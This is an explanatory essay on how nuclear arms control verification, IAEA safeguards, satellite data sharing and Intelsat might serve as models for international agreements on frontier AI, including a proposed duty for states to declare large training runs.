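# Nuclear inspection, satellite data sharing and other past technology agreements as models for AI

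## Background: the agreements and the comparison with AI

International technology agreements are arrangements between states to limit a dangerous technology or share a valuable one. Many include verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping the agreement. States first attempted such an agreement for nuclear technology in 1946, when the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission. The attempt failed when the Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch plan, a US proposal for international limits on nuclear development (Backovsky and Bryson, *Going Nuclear?*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Over the next decades governments signed agreements on missiles, nuclear tests, and chemical and biological weapons, and others on sharing images taken from aircraft and satellites. Since 2023 company heads, officials and researchers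 have proposed these agreements as models for governing advanced AI.

The table below lists the agreements that matter most for the comparison with AI. It draws on Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, for the nuclear treaties, and on Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), *Governing dual-use technologies*, for the chemical and biological conventions.

| Agreement | Dates | Purpose | Verification |
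|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Agency founded 1957; treaty opened for signature 1968 | Promote civilian nuclear energy while keeping more states from getting the bomb | Yes: agency inspectors check nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | From SALT I (1972) to New START (2011 to February 2026) | Limit, and later cut, the two sides' long-range and intermediate-range nuclear arms | Yes: satellites at first; on-site inspections too under the INF Treaty (1987), START I and New START |
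| Nuclear test bans | Partial ban 1963; US-Soviet limits on explosive power 1974 and 1976; comprehensive ban 1996, not in force | Limit or end nuclear test explosions | Yes, mostly by distant sensors, now including a network of about 300 stations |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened for signature 1972 | Ban biological weapons | No formal process |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force 1997 | Ban chemical weapons and destroy existing stocks | Yes: inspectors from a dedicated body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
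| Open Skies Treaty | Signed 1992, in force 2002; the United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 | Reduce fear of surprise attack | The treaty was itself a means of checking: members flew over one another's territory with agreed cameras |
| Satellite data sharing | Weather data since the 1960s; disaster images since 2000 | Give every participant better data than it could collect alone | None of the arms-control kind |

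An agreement can have a "yes" in the last column even if its checks did not always run. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but Wasil and colleagues point out that it became harder for either to confirm that the other was doing so.

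### Three kinds of arrangement

People who apply this history to AI often treat it as a single body of experience. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda objects to this in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon. Panda (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work from the checks that rival powers run on each other, and observes that AI writers tend to conflate the two. Satellite data sharing fits neither category.

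The IAEA is an international body that checks that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors try to detect in good time the loss of a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which the making of a bomb can no longer be ruled out. Nearly all the states that accept these checks have promised never to own nuclear weapons. The bargain is openly unequal. Baker counts ten states that are not bound by this promise, five because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as nuclear powers and five because they belong to no treaty that contains it.

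In arms control verification, by contrast, both sides own the weapons and intend to keep some, and each wants to know whether the other is observing the agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors rather than the IAEA's. According to Panda, verification has no standard form, since the checks under the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, were extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network for the comprehensive test ban works entirely from a distance.

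States that share data, by contrast, are not under suspicion. National weather services exchange satellite observations because every forecast improves when all of them contribute. Under a charter dating from 2000, space agencies supply images to countries struck by floods or earthquakes. If a member withholds data, the others have less to work with, but they have no reason to conclude that it has a secret weapon. Because of this, such schemes can last for decades without inspectors, but they also offer little guidance on detecting cheating.

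Some institutions do not fit this distinction neatly. The OPCW, an international body like the IAEA, oversees the destruction of weapons as well as checking civilian chemical plants. The distinction still matters a good deal for AI. An agency that inspected American and Chinese data centres so that each government could trust the other would serve the same purpose as the missile treaties, whatever it was called. The IAEA is a better model where a state has accepted limits on its civilian computing and wants to prove that it is keeping to them.

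### Transparency that others can test

Many proposals for AI call for transparency, which on its own means only disclosure. Transparency is verifiable when others can check the disclosed information against evidence that the disclosing party does not control.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of the gap. Its members share information voluntarily and raise suspicions through consultation, but it has no formal inspection process. Other members therefore had no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, whatever the Soviet Union reported about them. The Soviet Union was meanwhile developing biological weapons in secret, and according to Wasil and colleagues, the world learned of the programme from defectors, not through the convention. If the convention had given inspectors access to the laboratories, they could have checked the Soviet reports against what they found.

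Similarly, an AI company that publishes the results of its own safety tests is being transparent. Its disclosure becomes verifiable once an outsider can repeat the tests and confirm that the tested model is the one the company runs.

### What an AI agreement would have to check

Modern AI depends on specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers of the most capable systems, often called frontier models, use thousands of these chips at once in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. Backovsky and Bryson reject the view that software is too ephemeral to govern, because computation needs space and energy, and the sites need protection much as nuclear power plants do.

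Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could perform 8.6 × 10^21 in 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, and 10,000 such chips could perform 8.6 × 10^25. Actual totals are lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A limit on compute appeals to treaty designers because anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and their hours of use can calculate the most work they could have done.

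A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The model starts as a vast set of more or less random numbers, which the run adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The finished numbers are called the model weights. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. This also takes compute, often on the same chips in the same data centres.

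These distinctions determine what inspectors would have to check. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* gives the example of an agreement that caps the compute used to train new models. Inspectors could in principle check such a cap by looking at hardware. Baker gives the example of a rule that developers must stop a large training run once the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. Checking that would require testing the model itself.

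Private companies design the chips, own most of the large data centres and keep the weights of the leading models, although some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. When governments built the present nuclear order in the mid-1950s, the risky technology was largely in state hands, a contrast that Röhrlich discusses in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. A government that signed an AI agreement would mainly be making promises about what its companies would do. This has some precedent, since owners of civilian reactors and chemical plants have been subject to international inspections for decades.

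### How the "IAEA for AI" entered the debate

Backovsky and Bryson trace the public discussion back at least to April 2023, when the technology ethicist Rumman Chowdhury called in *Wired* for global oversight of AI. The idea reached a much larger audience in May. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and its head, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. OpenAI also suggested that month that the most powerful future systems would eventually need something like the IAEA, and hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a statement that put controlling AI on a level with preventing nuclear war.

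The comparison quickly drew opposition, much of it from people who knew the nuclear field. Backovsky and Bryson list Bill Drexel, Michael Depp, Ian J. Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik among those who advised against copying nuclear governance too closely. Backovsky and Bryson disagreed with these critics, though they thought the useful lesson lay in how the IAEA combines independence with technical skill, more than in any likeness between uranium and software.

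Baker reviewed how states had checked compliance with more than a dozen nuclear agreements. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development on specialised chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. A year later, Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and judged that any international agreement on AI would probably need effective verification as its foundation. Both studies are about what might work, because the researchers had no AI agreement to examine.

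Governments moved more slowly. At a British summit in 2023, more than 20 of them, including the United States and China, acknowledged that many of AI's risks are international. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of the leading AI companies, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). In July 2026, all UN members met in Geneva for their first dedicated discussion of AI governance.

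The nuclear comparison returned in September 2026, this time in the diplomacy of heads of government. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed his own "technology stability" body. It likened the leaders' push to the early nuclear arms treaties. Two days after the call appeared, Altman reminded the UN Security Council that competing countries had come together before over a powerful new technology. Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic,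 asked the same meeting for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Commentators again disagreed, though not along quite the same lines. Kluth (2026) argued in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* for learning from Cold War thinking, while Gibbons (2026) warned in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Panda finds the analogy troubled in general but considers verification one of the few places where it helps. In October, on the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) added that governing AI at home was more urgent than building international frameworks. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely because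 the technology's spread is so hard to control, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

### What exists in December 2026

No international AI agreement with international verification exists today. The September call implies this, since its signatories asked others to explore an institution that could make verification possible. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India, which would matter most, had not signed by the day after publication, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless hoped to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

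The Paris Call of 9 November went further in one respect, because companies signed it alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither the United States nor China. The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a common format. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluators. This could produce verifiable transparency about companies, but it leaves the checking to national authorities and outside evaluators rather than an IAEA-like body. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks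 teeth.

Washington and Beijing have so far produced a dialogue on AI and an understanding about weapons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

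The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closer to real checking because it lets the European Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. But it applies only to companies that do business in the EU, and it gives no state a way to check on a rival. The Lowy Institute article, published five days after the Security Council meeting, said that the technical and governance tools for verifying an AI agreement still have to be built.

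## Finding terms that rivals can accept

Verification tools are of little use until a government lets others use them on its territory, and rivals have seldom agreed to that. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of global output. In principle, two rivals could negotiate the outcome their arms would have secured and save the money, but they rarely do.

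Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals struggle to agree on arms control because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack the base. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they think this cannot be the full explanation, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can open its territory to inspectors. With enough inspectors, cheating would be discovered at once and states would not need to trust each other.

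### How much monitoring a deal needs, and how much it can bear

Their model has two states: a host, which could arm, and a monitor, which could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. Arming is expensive for the host, and every response is expensive for the monitor. A deal saves these costs. The monitor can pass part of the saving to the host as a reward for staying unarmed, in the form of a better settlement of whatever they are quarrelling over. The host keeps its side if the reward it risks losing outweighs what it could gain by arming in secret. Where the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites, Coe and Vaynman write the condition as:

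δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the value left over once each side gets what it would have without a deal, so it is the largest reward the monitor could offer without losing from the deal. λ is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices a round that fails. W is what the host could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it, k is the cost of a round of arming, and δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The chance of losing the reward includes λ because a host that had succeeded in arming would reveal its new strength to get a better bargain.

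Suppose a state gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability p. On average, a state that cheats gains (1 − p)G and loses pL, so cheating stops being worthwhile only when p is greater than G/(G + L). With invented values of 3 for G and 1 for L, the chance of detection has to be more than 75%. Doubling the loss would lower that threshold to 60%, and doubling the gain instead would raise it to about 86%.

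This arithmetic always favors more monitoring because it leaves out what access teaches the monitor, some of which could be used in a war. Beyond some point, the monitor would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, and a host that foresees this will not allow that much access. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is within the limit the host can safely accept. In the illustration, a host that could safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance of detection would get no deal, even though both sides might be better off with one.

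In a result they call counterintuitive, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be available if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. However much the host could gain by cheating, it could keep admitting inspectors until detection was close to certain. A strong temptation to cheat is an obstacle because the monitor then has to ask for more access, and access usually reveals other secrets.

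How much an inspection reveals depends on what is being limited and what is near it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and takes place in a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, looks much like ordinary explosives testing, and could happen at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit them all. How much an inspection reveals also depends on the country, because one with a free press and civilian-owned plants has less left to hide than one whose army runs the factories and guards the regime.

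### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. The first is the confrontation between the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein and had penetrated the inspection teams. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. In captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

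American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence for why Saddam refused, but it is much harder to know whether the United States would have left him in power once it was sure he had disarmed.

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell how far it had gone. Inspectors could do this, and Britain and France both accepted that Allied supervision of Germany in the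 1920s had worked.

Britain refused inspection for itself because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspectors would have shown France, an ally, that Britain could not keep its promise to defend the French. A country may therefore refuse inspection to hide weakness from its friends as well as its enemies.

The Cold War offers closer comparisons. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but reached the similar SALT I agreement in 1972, after reconnaissance satellites had made it possible to check compliance without inspectors. The INF talks covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second, from 1985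 to 1987, it asked for inspectors at a single missile factory, with a sensor designed to hide the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence, and the two states then signed a treaty on the missiles they had failed to agree on in the first round.

This pair is the best evidence for the theory, but the inspection terms were not the only change, since Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985. Vaynman's later book gives such upheavals a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

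The arms races in the three periods were large, accounting for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. States have also signed many agreements without solving the inspection problem. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and called this a fragile political choice. Each side may be able to check some of these agreements from outside, as with battleships, but this is not true of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke in secret.

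### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In 1946 the terms on offer were much further apart than in any later missile talks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan that consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up for the US State Department early that year. The consultants thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be left far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

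Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it harder to accept. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no state able to veto the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up almost nothing in the early stages. The United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both at the start.

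On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, though only the United States had any to destroy. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that the three months would run from signature, while Zaidi and Dafoe count them from the treaty's entry into force. Each country would set penalties under its own laws, the veto would remain, and a committee would work out how to police production.

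Gromyko's terms were extremely hard to verify. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. Yet Gromyko left inspection for later. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), complained in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that the proposal obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection". He suggested that his own government, if it could do so sincerely, offer to discuss control of all weapons on the condition that inspectors could go freely into military establishments.

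Neither plan succeeded. In the late December vote, ten states supported Baruch's proposal, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Others understood the abstentions as a veto, although formally they were not. The Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to a US Energy Department history on its OSTI site.

Zaidi and Dafoe apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to this failure. They find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. They also think the talks would have failed for several other reasons. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to the Soviet records in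 the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Because several causes could each have been enough to end the talks, the episode fits the theory but does little to confirm it. Its clearest lesson is that a rival will not give up its secrets or its weapons first and wait to see what the other side does.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had moved much closer, at least on paper, in their negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, the two sides also discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither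 came from a seismologist.

A second illustration shows how such a judgment could lead a government to demand seven inspections rather than three. Suppose instruments record 30 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would have a 43% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 76% chance. A government that thinks the gain from secret testing is three times the loss from being caught needs a chance of detection above 75%, so it will insist on seven. If it thinks the gain is only half the loss, it needs a chance above 33%, and three inspections are enough. Better seismographs would reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but governments would still have to judge how much a few secret tests are worth.

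A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, which opponents of a test ban could exploit. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the verification debates, describes how opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out.

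Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, hawks and doves fight over monitoring because the trade-off prevents governments from simply accepting whatever level would satisfy the hawks. The test-ban talks fit either account. The Soviet Union feared espionage, and even seven inspections would have left some uncertainty for opponents to use. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, not just the number of inspections. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

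### What brought other states in

Negotiators can also make a deal easier by giving the host more to lose if it breaks the agreement, such as benefits that would then stop. In the first illustration, a larger loss (L) lowers the chance of detection that inspectors have to achieve.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers benefits to countries that accept inspection. Its fourth article affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members able to help others promise to do so with equipment, materials and knowledge. Under the third article, members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. A government that wanted reactors or fuel therefore had a reason to admit inspectors even if it trusted no one. It also gained when its neighbours accepted inspection, because they were then less likely to develop a bomb in secret.

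Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because inspectors mostly visited civilian plants, which hold few military secrets. The 2015 agreement with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where weapons-related tests had reportedly taken place. Critics called this a gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted a deal that covered the bases, because access to them could have given the United States targets for a later attack.

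Critics have called this bargain unequal since the treaty began. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and does not oblige them to accept the inspections that other members must. In the sixth article they promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, condemned the arrangement as nuclear apartheid.

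Most governments tolerate the inequality in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 members, but they still resent it. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer use the threat of letting it expire as leverage. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

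An AI agreement that let two or three countries train the most capable models and inspected everyone else would invite the same complaint of unfairness as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its founders might have less to offer in return. Few countries could build a reactor without help in 1968, but anyone can now download a capable AI model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear framework altogether, on the ground that AI is a general-purpose technology. Countries might still accept inspection in exchange for benefits, but only for things that remain scarce, such as advanced chips or access to the best models.

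Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, handled inequality differently. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreement that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed in 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they received satellite links, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies could also win contracts in proportion to the members' investment if price and quality were competitive.

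Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, allocated votes by each member's use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and a cap on new members' votes ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but to pass 14 important kinds it needed other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, which meant some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held that share, so their votes would then be enough. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

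The allies accepted American control partly because they had no alternative. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but found that their technology was not good enough. They also won a commitment to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and the American company that managed the satellites was to hand over the job by 1979. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons never won anything comparable.

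Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for a US-led joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. It concedes that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses. The bigger problem with using Intelsat as a model for an agreement between rivals is that it wasn't one. The United States wanted it largely to win influence at the Soviet Union's expense, armed forces set up their own satellites, and the Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971. Intelsat's voting rules show how a leading country can bring its allies into a venture, but they are much less useful for deciding what the United States and China might let each other see.

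### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, addresses that question with a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on specified chips. They forbid such runs unless the developer has declared them and allows monitoring. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large data centres must by law keep records that would reveal tampering. A jointly governed technical body compares the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and asks for access if it finds a discrepancy. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

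Such an agreement would give each side warning without capping what either could build, which makes it easier to accept than a ban. Daley thinks it would be worth having only if both governments expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up exceeds the benefit of concealment. He assumes these conditions hold and does not try to prove it.

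Data centres are large and visible, like interwar battleships, and they depend on a concentrated supply of chips. But they also resemble aircraft factories, because the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and the armed forces. To check that a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley notes that the monitor could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

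An AI system that can spot an undeclared run in a stream of records can also infer from them how often a laboratory experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival can also store the records and analyze them later with better systems. Daley expects a loop in which fear of spying leads the host to restrict its data, leaving doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents would use that doubt to demand more access, which would revive the fear of spying. He proposes designing the monitoring so that the host can check exactly what it reveals, but says that whether this would work against a determined state is conjecture.

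His example also leaves out other countries with chips, cloud services or data centres. A real agreement would need many of them to join, and they would want something in return, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

### If one side expects a lasting lead

The most serious objection is that a country may gain more from winning the AI race than from any agreement. Daley grants that a large enough lead could bring a durable and decisive advantage. Warning would then help the trailing country and weaken the leader, so the leader would have no reason to take part. NIPP, an American think tank, voices the American suspicion that China knows it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up.

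Nuclear weapons offered a natural stopping point that AI may lack. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can strike back after any attack, further weapons add little, but they see no obvious plateau in the strategic value of AI. In the first illustration, this means G has no clear upper limit. If G were 99 and L were 1, inspectors would have to catch more than 99% of violations. A decisive lead would also reduce L, because the violator might be too far ahead to punish by the time anyone found out. Daley adds that the violator could by then have trained the model and copied it.

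Coe and Vaynman find that even a huge temptation to cheat does not rule out a deal if monitoring can be made nearly perfect without exposing anything else. The monitor would know about any violation as soon as it began and would be no worse placed to respond than without a deal. But this depends on monitoring that gives nothing else away and on both sides saving money by holding back, as they do with missiles. AI may not meet these conditions. Training an AI system can bring in revenue, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover limits that sacrifice something valuable to the civilian economy. Their result therefore supports a duty to declare training runs, which can still go ahead, more strongly than a ban on them.

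Leaders are poor judges of how long a technological lead will last. In 1946 many American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly of the atomic bomb for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested a bomb the following year. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in September 1944 that others could catch up within four years, an estimate that was off by less than a year. An AI lead might not be equally short, but this history shows that a government can turn down a deal because of a lead it is about to lose.

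Some critics think a race is the wrong picture. Gibbons cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the present contest "Manhattan Project 2". She sees less danger in a rival finishing first than in people misusing models after companies release them, and argues that the US government needs time to deal with those threats. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, similarly warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the arms race. If these critics are right, the prize for winning, and therefore G, is smaller than the objection assumes.

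A defender of the objection can answer that if Washington and Beijing both believe the winner takes everything, they will bargain on that belief whether or not it is true. Gibbons's examples suggest that at least some American officials think this way. Changing their minds could therefore help an agreement as much as better sensors would, though it would take longer and nobody could verify that it had happened.

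LaRoche and Panda want domestic rules first, though they also call them the harder task. Daley's example gives a practical reason for that order. His monitoring body would depend on records that domestic law required American and Chinese companies to keep. A government without such a law could sign the agreement, but it would have very little to declare.

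## Choosing what to count

A duty to declare large training runs can work only if both governments agree on what "large" means and can measure it. Nuclear negotiators had an easier version of this problem, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both.

### Why nuclear inspectors weigh material

Inspectors can count nuclear material but not knowledge. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) pointed out that the key technical information for compressing a bomb's core was already available in unclassified publications. Baker notes that obtaining the material is the hardest step in making a weapon, harder than design or assembly. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation.

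A country can get bomb material either by enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 above the 0.7% found in nature, or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to separate the plutonium. Power reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that this creates a clear line between peaceful and military use, which makes non-proliferation much easier, and that AI has no such line.

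The IAEA plans its inspections around an amount of material and a length of time. The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's current safeguards glossary with the detection goals in the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
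| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either of these inside used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. Inspectors can work to longer time goals in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

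Committees of experts chose these figures. The agency has cited a 1967 UN document as the source of the 8 kg and 25 kg figures, and its advisory group on safeguards proposed the full set of goals in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group carefully described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The quantities have not changed in the almost 50 years since.

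Cochran and Paine thought the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures for how much material a bomb requires were far too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and they calculated that the same design with 3 kg would still have produced an explosion of about one kiloton. In 1951 the United States tested a device with only 1 to 2 kg. Cochran and Paine wanted the figures cut eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The agency responds that its figures allow for material lost in manufacturing and describe a first bomb by an inexperienced state.

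The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium also partly reflects how much inspection governments will pay for. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of funds.

Cochran objects to the time goals for a different reason. He accepts that a prepared state could make bomb parts from metal in 7 to 10 days, since Los Alamos apparently finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A goal of one month therefore allows the state to finish before anyone notices. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a bomb.

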